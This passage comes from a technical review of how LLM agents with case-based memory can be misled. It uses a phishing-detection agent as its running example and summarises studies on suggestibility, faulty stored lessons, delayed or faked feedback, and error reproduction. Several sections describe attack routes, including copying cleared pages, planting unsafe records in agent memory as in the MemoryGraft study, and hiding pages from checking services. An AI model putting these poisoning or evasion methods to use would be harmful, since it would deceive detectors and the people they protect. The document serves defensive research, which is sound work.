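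LLMs probably have the necessary knowledge, as the optimists claim, but the formula doesn't require them to use it. A function that returns the old verdict unchanged also fits the definition, so we need to look at what models do when given an old solution.

### How easily a stored explanation sways a model

*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven sets of questions. After a model answered a training question, a second copy of it saw the correct answer and wrote a critique restating that answer, explaining why it was correct and drawing a broader lesson. For each test question, the model read the five most similar training questions with their critiques.

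This raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points over having no memory. Retrieving the same questions with only their correct answers gained 3.5 points, so the critiques themselves helped. They also reduced the text that reasoning models generated before answering by about 32 percent. Hassell and colleagues suggest that the models used the critiques' conclusions in place of their own reasoning.

To find out how far this trust goes, they wrote critiques for the test questions themselves, some from the correct answer and some from a wrong answer presented as correct. They define suggestibility as

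$$S=\text{accuracy with truthful critiques}-\text{accuracy with misleading critiques}.$$

These are the results for two of the models on three factual tasks:

| Model and task | No memory | Truthful critique | Misleading critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ranking | 81.6% | 100% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5, medical citations | 90.0% | 98.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5, medical statements | 70.0% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ranking | 38.8% | 64.0% | 36.0% |
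| Llama 4 Scout, medical citations | 85.6% | 90.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, medical statements | 72.4% | 95.2% | 27.2% |

The ranking result is the most worrying for a detector. Those questions ask the model to sort five items by three conditions, so everything it needs is in the question. GPT-5 solved more than 80 percent of them unaided but got about three quarters wrong after reading a misleading critique. An agent is in a similar position when it looks at a suspicious page alongside an old, confidently worded explanation of why the page is harmless.

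The test exaggerates the danger in one respect, because each critique was about the same question the model had to answer. An ordinary memory returns critiques of other questions, and the model has to decide whether they apply. On the medical statements, real retrieved critiques left GPT-5's accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.2 percent. But if an attacker copies a cleared page, the retrieved case appears to be about the same page, and its explanation seems to apply in full.

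Across all the models and tasks, higher suggestibility went with larger gains from memory, with a moderate correlation of 0.40, so the results don't support ignoring memory. Llama 4 Scout was the hardest to mislead and also benefited least. An agent needs to be selective about which critiques it follows, but the suggestibility score doesn't measure this, because a model that follows every critique scores highest. All six models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

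Notes can also affect judgements of unrelated material. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave five Claude models a memory tool and let them take notes on harmless conversations. Some users in these conversations wanted empathy, while others were frustrated that someone had reassured them instead of correcting a mistake. The models then gave feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The study concludes that such notes can cause both flattery and excessive criticism. Nobody had planted anything false, so checking the notes for accuracy wouldn't have solved the problem.

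### Linking a lesson to its evidence

If a model tends to believe a stored explanation, one remedy is to let it look up where the explanation came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, first examined 355 failures by agents with five kinds of memory, all on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs and traced 52 percent of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed:

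| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was valid but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid item | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better item | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

Wrong lessons are common because each past run has only one label, success or failure, and the model that writes the lesson has to guess which of the run's many actions mattered. In one household simulation, a stored rule was that a task ends once an object is next to a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule and failed a task it could otherwise solve.

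Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace system keeps three linked layers: short lessons, a summary of why each run succeeded or failed, and the complete run. The agent reads all the lessons at the start. It is instructed to open the complete run behind a lesson when the lesson lacks necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

WikiTrace averaged 90.2 across eight sets of tasks, from household simulations to customer service, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links and 79.5 for the agent without memory. Regression, the rate at which an agent with memory fails tasks that it usually solves without it, fell from 6.5 percent with lessons alone to 4.5 percent with links. Running the agent again without memory gave 9.7 percent, so both kinds of memory made it more consistent. Adding the links raised the cost per task by 17 percent.

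In the three text-based simulations, consulting old runs helped most when something had already gone wrong. WikiTrace then beat the unlinked lessons by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when the agent consulted an old run without any sign of trouble. The agent changed its plan in 43 percent of the runs in which it opened its sources, most often by revising a lesson.

No attacker took part in these experiments, and a phishing page that imitates a legitimate shop would avoid all the triggers for opening an old run. Suppose the agent has learned that shops using a certain payment company are harmless. This lesson comes from a successful run, contains enough detail and conflicts with nothing. Judging a phishing page safe produces no error message, so the agent doesn't learn that it was wrong. If it opened the old run anyway, it would find that the payment button did lead to the payment company,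 which confirms that the lesson was true of last month's page. To catch the attack, the agent also has to check where the button leads on the current page.

*Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, by McConomy, Bond and colleagues, tested something closer to that second check. Three models received a library of 87 patterns of AI risk, each with the conditions under which it arises, and descriptions of ten AI systems in real estate. For each system, the models had to pick the ten most applicable patterns. One version of the instructions made the model mark every condition of each candidate pattern as present, partly present or absent, and quote the evidence, before giving a judgement. The table shows how many of an expert's five choices the models found.

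| Model | No set structure | "Think step by step" | Check every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 53% | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% | 47% | No usable answer |

Checking conditions made a large difference to Grok's results but no detectable difference to GPT-4o's. In all 30 runs, DeepSeek R1 ran out of room before it finished the required format. The right answers came from a single expert, the paper's lead author, though he fixed them before seeing any output. The result is encouraging for replay, but an operator would have to test replay separately on each model.

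Another version included a sceptical agent that challenged every proposed pattern and insisted on explicit support in the text. This removed valid patterns whose conditions a reader had to infer. Phishing pages are even less likely to contain explicit evidence of fraud, so an agent that drops every suspicion it can't support with a quote would help the attacker.

### Are the recorded reasons the real ones?

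Replay needs a record of the reasons on which a decision depended. PRODIGY's planner records its reasons as it decides, in the same data structures it uses to decide. When it chooses an operator to achieve a goal, it stores a link to that goal and can test the link later. The record is imperfect because some entries mark arbitrary choices, and the stated cause of a failure is only the planner's best attribution.

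An LLM's trajectory is a weaker record. The tool calls and their results are reliable because the surrounding software logs them. But the model generates the explanation of why those results led to the verdict, and that explanation may be plausible while leaving out what actually determined the verdict. In Hassell and colleagues' experiment, critics wrote explanations for false answers that misled the same model almost every time on the medical statements. A convincing explanation in memory is therefore weak evidence that the verdict was sound. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis of failures, which describes the agent's stated reasoning and not necessarily what produced the outcome.

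Replay can still work with reasons that the model made up afterwards, provided that they would really support the verdict. If the explanation is that the payment company receives the card number, the agent should check this again even if the model had relied on the shop's professional appearance. But if the explanation doesn't mention that appearance, nobody rechecks the real basis for the verdict. Researchers could test for such omissions by changing the stated facts on a page one at a time and running the agent again without memory. If removing a stated reason never changes the verdict, the agent was probably relying on something else.

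Even an honest list of reasons will be incomplete. The agent cleared the shop partly because the page had no form of its own for card numbers, but people and models seldom write down what they didn't find. Suppose the criminals leave the payment button alone and add a fake card form above it. Every finding in the table would still be true, so an agent using replay would approve each step and clear the page. An agent that looked at the page afresh might notice the form.

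PRODIGY's best method of comparing problems had the same blind spot, because it was designed to ignore facts that had played no part in the old solution, such as the key to a door that the robot never used. This is sensible when no attacker is changing the problem to cause a mistake. A phishing detector should also compare the stored copy of the page with the new one and list everything that has been added. That list would include the fake card form, whatever reasons the agent had recorded.

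## Revision: finding out whether a decision was right

Revision happens after the agent decides, when someone tests the decision and repairs it if it was wrong. A cook can tell that a recipe was bad by tasting the dish. But when a phisher tricks an agent into clearing a page, the record of that decision looks the same as the record of a correct one until a victim notices the theft and reports it.

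### Where feedback comes from

Much CBR research has assumed that feedback will arrive. In security work, feedback can come from several sources, and an attacker can interfere with most of them.

| Feedback | When it arrives | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Right after the decision | Nothing, but this rarely exists outside benchmarks |
| The outcome, such as a victim's complaint | Days or months later, if ever | Make the theft hard to notice, or send false reports |
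| A check by an outside service | After the service has examined the page | Show the service a harmless version of the page |
| The agent's own verdict | Right after the decision | Deceive the agent |

An agent that treats its own verdict as the outcome records every mistake as a correct decision. MemoPhishAgent's operators do slightly better because outside services check the pages it flags. But the services check only those pages, so the operators learn about false alarms but not about attacks the agent missed.

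Victims' complaints do cover cleared pages, but they can be slow and rare. Suppose attackers get $\lambda$ copies of a page past the agent each day, victims report a share $\rho$ of them, and each report takes $D$ days to arrive. The average number of copies that get through before the first correction is about

$$\frac{1}{\rho}+\lambda D.$$

In an invented example, an agent lets through 20 copies of an attack a day, people report 5 percent of them, and each report takes seven days to reach the agent. On average, the first copy reported is the 20th, and another 140 get through before the report arrives. If the attackers stop within a week, the agent learns about the campaign only after it has ended.

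Missing reports also make the memory look more reliable than it is. If the agent was wrong about 50 of the 1,000 pages it cleared, and victims report 5 percent of those errors, the records contain only two or three. The agent's error rate on cleared pages then appears to be about 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent.

### Learning from a soggy vegetable

The recipe planner CHEF could learn a lot from a single failure because its feedback was good. Hammond reports in *CHEF* that it stored failures and repairs alongside successful plans. When a recipe went wrong, CHEF worked out the cause, used that explanation to find possible repairs, chose one and saved the repaired recipe. In one run it stir-fried beef and broccoli together, and the broccoli came out soggy because the beef had released water into the pan. CHEF then changed the recipe to cook them separately.

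CHEF filed each successful plan under the goals it met and the problems it avoided, and each failure under the features that predicted it. When someone later asked for chicken with snow peas, another meat with a crisp vegetable, CHEF could predict soggy peas before choosing a recipe and search for a plan that prevented them. In *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, Hammond calls this "anticipate and avoid" and contrasts it with the usual practice of making a plan and then debugging it.

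For the shop with the changed payment button, the explanation would be that card numbers went to an unrelated address. The agent could file the failure under payment buttons that lead to unexpected places, so the warning would apply to any shop. Without an explanation, the agent has only a record that one page resembling a shop was phishing, and similar harmless cases can easily outvote it.

CHEF's task was easier than phishing detection, though. It tested recipes in a simulator and could trace the simulator's rules backwards to find the true cause of a failure. Its ingredients also didn't adapt to what it learned, whereas phishers who discover that agents now follow payment buttons can collect card numbers some other way. The old warning is then still true but no longer predicts the next attack.

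### Which move lost the game?

Sometimes an agent has clearly failed, but it isn't clear which decision was wrong. A player who loses a game may have made only one bad move, and the result doesn't show which one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) studies it in tic-tac-toe, where a program can calculate whether each move was among the best available.

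They started from *Memento*, the case-based agent design, in which a language model scores how well each finished task went. A game needs no such judge, because the rules settle the result. In the simplest version, every move receives the result of the whole game. If the agent makes moves $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and the game ends with result $r$, the credit for each move is

$$c_t=r\quad\text{for every } t.$$

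When an agent loses because of one bad move out of four, this rule labels three sound moves as bad.

In the full system, REAPER, the language model reviews each finished game and assesses whether each move was sound at the time, whether it helped or hurt the final result, and whether it had its intended effect. When the agent later reaches a similar position, REAPER presents an old move as an example to follow only if the move was sound and did not hurt the result. It presents all other moves as mistakes to avoid.

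After every 20 learning games, the model condenses the new reviews and its existing rules into a fresh list of about 20 rules. These must be general principles that don't mention particular board positions, so that they can help in positions the agent has never seen. Rewriting the list also lets the model drop rules that recent games contradict.

Rada and Lisý tested the system with GPT-5 nano, a small model. Each run had five rounds of 20 learning games and 50 test games, and they repeated every setup ten times. The opponent never makes a mistake, so the best possible result is a draw.

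| Version | Share of games drawn at the end |
|---|---|
| Direct port of *Memento* | 0 |
| Engineered version | 0.818 |
| Reviews of each move | 0.826 |
| Reviews and rules (full REAPER) | 0.868 |

Most of the games behind the zero ended because the agent made an invalid move or the software couldn't read its output, so the zero doesn't show that memory was useless. The engineered version fixed the format, removed duplicate cases, and retrieved a mix of cases with good and bad results. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.818 and 0.868, a difference of about 25 extra draws in 500 games, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The full system also generated less text per move.

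The memory's total contribution is less clear, because Rada and Lisý show the draw rate with an empty memory only in a chart. The same model, prompted once per move without memory, chose a best move 84 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for full REAPER. Some of that difference may come from REAPER's planning loop.

The reviews alone added less than one point, and most of the improvement came with the rules. The rules draw on the reviews, which Rada and Lisý consider the core of the method, but they didn't test rules drawn from game results alone. The reviews are also only the opinion of the same small model that played the games. The result of each game is certain, but the model's explanation for a loss may be wrong.

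The agent also has to be able to retrieve useful reviews when it needs them. REAPER normally searches by the raw board position. When Rada and Lisý had it search by a model-written description instead, performance fell because two descriptions of the same position often didn't match closely enough. MemoPhishAgent could have the same problem, since a model also writes its keywords.

The opponent plays optimally but doesn't adapt to what the agent has stored. This hardly affects what the agent should learn in tic-tac-toe, because correct play guarantees at least a draw against any opponent. A phishing detector has no such guarantee, and a rule that works against today's attackers can fail when they change tactics.

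Unfamiliar play can cause trouble for a model even when the opponent is weaker. In a separate test without memory, another model, GPT-OSS, drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against one that sometimes makes mistakes. Games that ended in an invalid or unreadable move rose from 8 to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent led the model into positions rare in its training data.

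### A memory of victories

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2025) describes EpicStar, a StarCraft II agent whose memory contains only winning games. In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies over thousands of steps and can't see much of what their opponent is doing. To fill the memory, a rule-based program played 20 games. Its five wins supplied 4,592 records, each with the game time, the situation and the action.

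During a new game, EpicStar searches its records from the same point in the game for the most similar situation and normally repeats the action recorded there. Every so often, a language model proposes new actions, which the agent uses when the action retrieved from memory is to do nothing.

With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 12 of 40 games (30 percent) against the "very hard" built-in opponents, compared with seven (17.5 percent) without the model's new actions. That difference could easily be luck. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, EpicStar won 15 percent of games at this level, while an earlier agent without a memory of past games had won 8.3 percent. This comparison is weak too, because Wu and Hu took the earlier agent's results from another paper instead of rerunning it under the same conditions.

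The built-in opponents have five set styles, such as attacking early or building up an economy first, and none of them studies EpicStar's memory. Wu and Hu warn that reusing past successes could make an agent overfit to styles it has already met. An agent that stores only wins also credits every action in a winning game, including the blunders, and has no failures from which to learn about a trap. A phishing detector that stored only its successes would be worse off, because it would count every unreported deception as a success.

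### Adjusting to a type of opponent

In poker, a player can bet well and still lose through bad luck, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was good, as Rubin and Watson point out in *Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker*. Rubin's *On the Construction, Maintenance and Analysis of Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker* (2013) describes players that adjust their stored decisions to the opponent's style.

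Each stored decision is a set of probabilities for folding, calling and raising. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. To play 10 percent more aggressively, the program moves a tenth of the calling probability to raising, which gives 0.1, 0.36 and 0.54.

Rubin first measured how adjustments between −10 and +10 percent affected winnings against 15 known opponents. In a new match, the program counts how often the opponent folds, checks, calls and bets in each of the four betting rounds. It compares these 16 numbers with those of the known opponents and picks the closest. If $w(x)$ is the amount that adjustment $x$ won against that known opponent, the program chooses among the best $N$ adjustments with probability

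$$P(x_i)=\frac{\max\{w(x_i)-w(0),0\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\{w(x_j)-w(0),0\}}.$$

The program chooses only adjustments that did better than leaving the decision alone, and it is twice as likely to choose one that gained twice as much as another. If none did better, it makes no adjustment.

The gains were small. Against known opponents, average winnings rose from 355 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand to between 361 and 366, depending on $N$. Against five opponents that Rubin had left out of the model, they rose from 105 to between 106 and 112, and only two of the five settings of $N$ gave a statistically significant gain. Against LittleRock, one of these five opponents, two settings turned a small profit into a small loss.

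The program uses only the last 300 hands, so it can respond when an opponent changes style. But all 20 opponents were imitations of competition programs, and none was trying to exploit the way the program adjusts. An opponent that knew about the 300-hand limit could play timidly for that long, then turn aggressive while the program still treated it as timid.

Another of Rubin's experiments suggests that a program can perform worse when results stay hidden. The program had several case bases, each imitating a different expert, and chose among them according to their results so far. In limit poker, which fixes the size of bets, combining case bases could beat relying on a single expert. In no-limit poker, choosing among them won an average of 0.96 big blinds per hand, while the best single case base won 1.29.

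Rubin gives several possible reasons, including larger swings in winnings and too little variety among the opponents. Another is that more no-limit hands end with a fold. His method for reducing the effect of luck works only when players show their cards, so folded hands gave the program noisier feedback. Phishers can also hide results, for example by waiting to use a stolen card until the victim has forgotten the page.

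### One correction or two

In *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, Yin and Leake tested what language models can learn from feedback that shows only whether an answer was right. Six models answered multiple-choice questions in school history, science and mathematics. Before answering each question, the model read the most similar earlier question, the answer it had given, and the feedback on that answer.

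In the single-feedback version, a model that had answered wrongly tried to explain its mistake, and the memory kept the case either way. In the double-feedback version, the model also answered again and received a second correction. The memory then kept the case only if one of the two answers was right. Only first answers counted towards accuracy. These are the averages across the six models:

| Subject | No memory | Single feedback | Double feedback |
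|---|---|---|---|
| History | 84.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Science | 80.9% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

On average, memory added about 2 points with single feedback and 3 with double feedback. The model phi-4, which rose from 78.8 to 90.9 percent, accounts for more than half of the single-feedback gain in mathematics. Single feedback made a statistically significant difference in four of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and double feedback was significantly better than single in three.

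A corrected mistake could help with a different question. One model misjudged which modern political position a passage by President Andrew Johnson resembled, then corrected itself. When later asked who had written the passage, it first read that earlier exchange and then answered correctly. Without memory, it had chosen Andrew Jackson.

In six of the 18 combinations, double feedback gave slightly lower accuracy than single feedback, though none of these drops was significant. Yin and Leake suggest that the longer records may have misled the models, or that the memory lost useful warnings by discarding questions the models never got right. Lucky guesses could also contribute. A model that guesses after ruling out one of four options has a one in three chance of being right, and if it is, the memory keeps its explanation as part of a success.

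This problem would be worse for phishing verdicts. There are only two possible answers, so a model told that its first answer was wrong can always get the second one right, even if it cannot identify what makes the page malicious.

### When the attacker controls the feedback

The game-playing agents learned from real results, and Yin and Leake's models learned from correct answers. Nobody delayed or falsified this feedback, so these experiments can't show how much of the gain would remain if an attacker did. MemoPhishAgent stored only its own verdicts, but memory raised its recall by 28 points, a far larger gain. Much of that gain seems to come from pages that reappear, which an agent can recognise without correction if it judged them correctly the first time.

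The agent needs correction when its own verdict was wrong, as when it clears a malicious copy of a shop it had cleared before. An attacker who delays or fakes the feedback on such copies could therefore keep the agent from learning about the new attack while leaving most of the everyday benefit of memory intact. To measure this, researchers could run the same agent against the same attack with true labels, with labels that arrive several hundred pages late, and with false labels on the copied pages only.

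False reports can hide a problem even when honest ones also arrive. Suppose an old case now leads to the right verdict in a share $a$ of decisions, and attackers supply a share $f$ of the reports, all of them favourable. If the honest reports are representative, the case's apparent success rate is

$$\hat a=(1-f)a+f.$$

If the case is right 20 percent of the time and half the reports are false, it appears right 60 percent of the time.

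Operators can rely less on reports by sending a random sample of cleared pages to an outside service. If 5 percent of those pages are attacks, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. If only half a percent are, the same chance requires about 600 pages, or 1 percent of the links MemoPhishAgent processes each week. Attackers can't choose which pages are sampled, but they may recognise the service's visits and show it a harmless page. The checks will work only if they look like visits from ordinary users.

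## Retention: how mistaken and planted cases enter memory and spread

An agent that learns from experience stores each case after deciding it, often before anyone has confirmed the decision. If the decision was wrong, the agent may follow it on the next similar page and store that verdict too, which leaves two wrong records for later pages to match. Attackers can start this process by deceiving the agent once or by planting a false case in its memory.

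### Unchecked answers become precedents

CBR developers have long known that mistaken cases can enter memory. Middlesex University's lecture note *Engineering CBR systems* explains that when a system adapts an old case to a new problem, the expert whose judgement went into the case base has never seen the result. The result may well be wrong, and storing wrong results progressively degrades the case base. The usual remedy is to keep new cases in a separate file until an expert approves them.

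At one minute per link, experts would need about 1,000 hours a week to approve everything that MemoPhishAgent processes, which is the work of 25 full-time reviewers. Leake and Whitehead's 2007 paper *Case Provenance* calls the expectation of prompt feedback a fallacy and cites a help desk whose average response rate was under 8 percent.

In their example of what can happen without feedback, a system decides on $20,000 loans by copying the decision for the applicant with the nearest income. It starts with two cases, a refusal at an income of $40,000 and an approval at $125,000. Three more people then apply, and the system stores each decision as it makes it.

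| Income | Storing nothing | Lowest income first | Highest income first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | Refused | Refused | Tie |
| $80,000 | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| $100,000 | Approved | Refused | Approved |

The system refuses the applicant with $100,000 only because two others applied earlier. Leake and Whitehead conclude that the order of the problems can determine what a system learns. In security work, attackers have some control over that order.

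A rough model shows how far unchecked storage can go. Let $w$ be the share of stored cases that are wrong, and $f$ the share of tasks on which the agent follows a stored case. A wrong case always leads to a wrong answer, while a correct case does so with probability $\delta$, because the new problem differs from the old one. When the agent investigates afresh, it errs with probability $e$. Its error rate on new tasks is then

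$$x=f\,[\,w+(1-w)\,\delta\,]+(1-f)\,e.$$

Suppose $f$ is 90 percent, $\delta$ is 2 percent and $e$ is 10 percent. With a fully correct memory, the agent errs on 2.8 percent of tasks, far fewer than an agent with no memory. But if it stores every answer, $w$ rises until it equals $x$, which happens at

$$x=\frac{f\delta+(1-f)e}{1-f(1-\delta)}\approx 24\%.$$

In the long run, the agent makes more than twice as many mistakes as it would with no memory. But if it starts with 100 correct cases and retrieves from its memory at random, it takes about 3,500 tasks to become worse than an agent with no memory, so an operator who tested it on a few hundred tasks would see only the benefit of memory.

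In the same model, a checker that keeps three quarters of the wrong answers out of memory and lets in all the correct ones holds the long-run error rate at 3.6 percent. So even an imperfect check is valuable, as long as it catches most mistakes. Attackers who imitate cleared pages increase the error rate by raising $\delta$.

### Similar inputs, similar outputs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what happens to real agents as their memories fill up. They tested three, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

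- A health-records agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient data. It received 2,392 questions and retrieved four past cases for each.
- A driving agent predicts a car's path from its current state. It received 2,000 situations and retrieved one past case for each. A prediction counts as a success if it stays close enough to the true path over three seconds.
- An intrusion detector reads measurements of network traffic between connected devices and picks one of 34 categories, most of them types of attack. It received 1,200 samples and retrieved three past cases for each.

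Each agent started with 100 or 180 prepared cases and followed one of four storage policies. The strictest policy kept only results that matched the known answers. The researchers intended this check to stand in for a human reviewer.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
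| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new on two tasks and made almost no difference on the third, intrusion detection. Storing only correct results was best on all three. On intrusion detection, the only security task, it gave 37 more correct answers out of 1,200 than storing nothing new, and some of those may be due to chance.

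The language-model judge approved 983 of the intrusion detector's 1,200 answers, although only about 728 were correct, so at least a quarter of the records added to memory were wrong. In the health-records task, records were approved when the agent signaled that it had finished, and at least 58 percent of the approved records had wrong answers. Accuracy still rose to 31.4 percent, possibly because code that runs to the end shows how to query the data even when its answer is wrong. A wrong phishing verdict is less useful, though the investigation behind it might still help.

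Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following, in which an agent's output tends to resemble a retrieved output when the new input closely resembles the retrieved input. They used a tool for detecting copied code to compare the health-records agent's programs, and measured the similarity of two driving paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ as $\exp(-\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2)$. As the memories grew, the agents found closer matches and produced outputs closer to the stored ones. The same pattern appeared with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

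Similar problems often have similar answers, so this correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied anything. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved situations but replaced its stored predictions with the true paths. Performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything, or whatever the judge approved, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as expected from the feedback loop. When it stored only good predictions, the gap gradually closed.

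Deleting records that have led to bad results can help too. One of the deletion rules considers a record after the agent has used it several times. If the tasks it was used on are $(q_1,e_1),\dots,(q_n,e_n)$ and $\Phi$ is the judge's score for each, the agent deletes the record when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Phi(q_m,e_m)\le\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold. This can remove a correct record that keeps misleading the agent, such as a genuine shop page that attackers now copy. Its effect depended on who judged the results:

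| Judge and policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Known answers, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped on every task when the known answers were used to judge records. When a language model was the judge, deletion lowered the intrusion detector's score by more than seven points. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the judge's limited knowledge of the task, which led it to remove good examples. The detector's memory also ended up slightly larger than without deletion, so the judge must have approved more new records while removing old ones. It may have been filling the memory with the kind of answer it tended to rate highly.

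A phishing detector in operation has no known answers to check against, so the language-model rows are the more realistic guide. They may be too optimistic, because nobody was trying to fool the judge. A page that convinces one model it is harmless will often convince another, so a second model would often miss the mistakes the attacker wanted.

In another test, the researchers sorted the tasks so that three different kinds arrived one after another. Selective storage and deletion performed almost as well as they had on mixed tasks. This suggests that they can handle new kinds of problem, but the correct answers to the old kinds stayed the same throughout the test. Those answers would change if an attacker copied pages that had already been cleared.

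### Rules that return after deletion

Deleting a mistake is harder when the agent also writes general rules from its cases. Suppose a phishing detector has learned the rule that pages with a certain payment company's logo are harmless. It then clears such pages quickly, without following their payment buttons, and its memory fills with short investigations that end in "harmless". If an operator deletes the rule but leaves those investigations, the agent will derive the same rule the next time it looks for lessons in them.

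Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They break it down into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the records behind a new rule include one that the agent made under a faulty rule, $\alpha$ the chance that the new rule is then faulty as well, and $\eta$ the chance that the agent stores it. The chance of all three is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

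Multiplying made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 gives 18 percent each time the agent writes a rule. Deleting the old rule prevents its direct use, but records made under it can still influence new rules until the agent stops using those records.

The paper's alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the trajectories and their outcomes but never stores the guidance drawn from them. For each task, the agent either reads similar old trajectories directly or writes new guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses between direct reading and these three kinds of guidance based on how each performed on similar earlier tasks, giving slightly more weight to recent results. It also sometimes tries options it has used less.

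Wang and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted tasks it hadn't seen. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Reflexion is the early system that stores verbal feedback, and "rules" also covers stored summaries and skills.

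| Model and environment | No memory | Reflexion | Trajectories | Rules | Trajectories and rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
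| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9 percent. Trajectories alone averaged 53.5 percent, rules alone 49.0, and both together 49.3. With Gemma, it scored below Reflexion on ALFWorld and below the combined memory on ScienceWorld. Both gaps were narrow, at about one task each, but so was its lead with Llama on WebShop.

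The paper's results are weaker than its title suggests. Agents without memory averaged about 41 percent, and every kind of memory in the table improved on that average. But with Llama, the weakest of the three models, trajectories and rules together did worse on ScienceWorld than no memory at all. ExpeL, which extracts insights in plain language, scored 7.2 percent with Llama on ALFWorld, compared with 29.3 percent without memory. It also did worse than no memory with Gemma on WebShop.

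The fairest test of discarding guidance compared two versions of the same agent, one that kept its guidance for later tasks and one that discarded it. On ALFWorld, keeping guidance lowered success from 54.7 to 26.7 percent with Llama and from 96.0 to 92.7 percent with Qwen. On WebShop, it lowered success by 12 and 7 points, respectively. These results are good evidence that stored guidance did harm in these settings, but they don't separate the harm of following old rules directly from the harm of writing them again.

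The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from flagged rules were themselves flagged more often than other rules. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both a rule and its descendants look harmful. Wang and colleagues describe the finding as an association, not proof of cause. A direct test would plant one faulty rule, let the agent work under it, delete the rule, and count how often it returns with and without the trajectories from that period.

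Stored rules can help, and they accounted for most of the gain in Rada and Lisý's tic-tac-toe agent, which always had the correct result of each game. Anti-Persistence also depends on correct outcomes, because it sorts trajectories into successes and failures before drawing guidance from them. A phishing detector that recorded an undetected theft as a success would base its temporary guidance on a false record, and would do so again for every similar page.

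### What planted cases do

The mistakes described so far come from the agent's own work. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) studied records that an attacker had written. It tested a GPT-4o data-analysis agent with 110 records in memory. Ten were planted and presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as methods that had worked before.

The researchers then made 12 ordinary requests, such as cleaning a dataset or preparing a report. The agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23, or 48 percent, were planted. Random retrieval would have returned between four and five planted records on average. A small share of the memory can therefore make up a large share of what the agent reads, because retrieval depends on how close a record is to the requests people make.

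The result is limited because Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the requests, and used only 12 requests. More importantly, they conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only what it retrieved, not what it did next.

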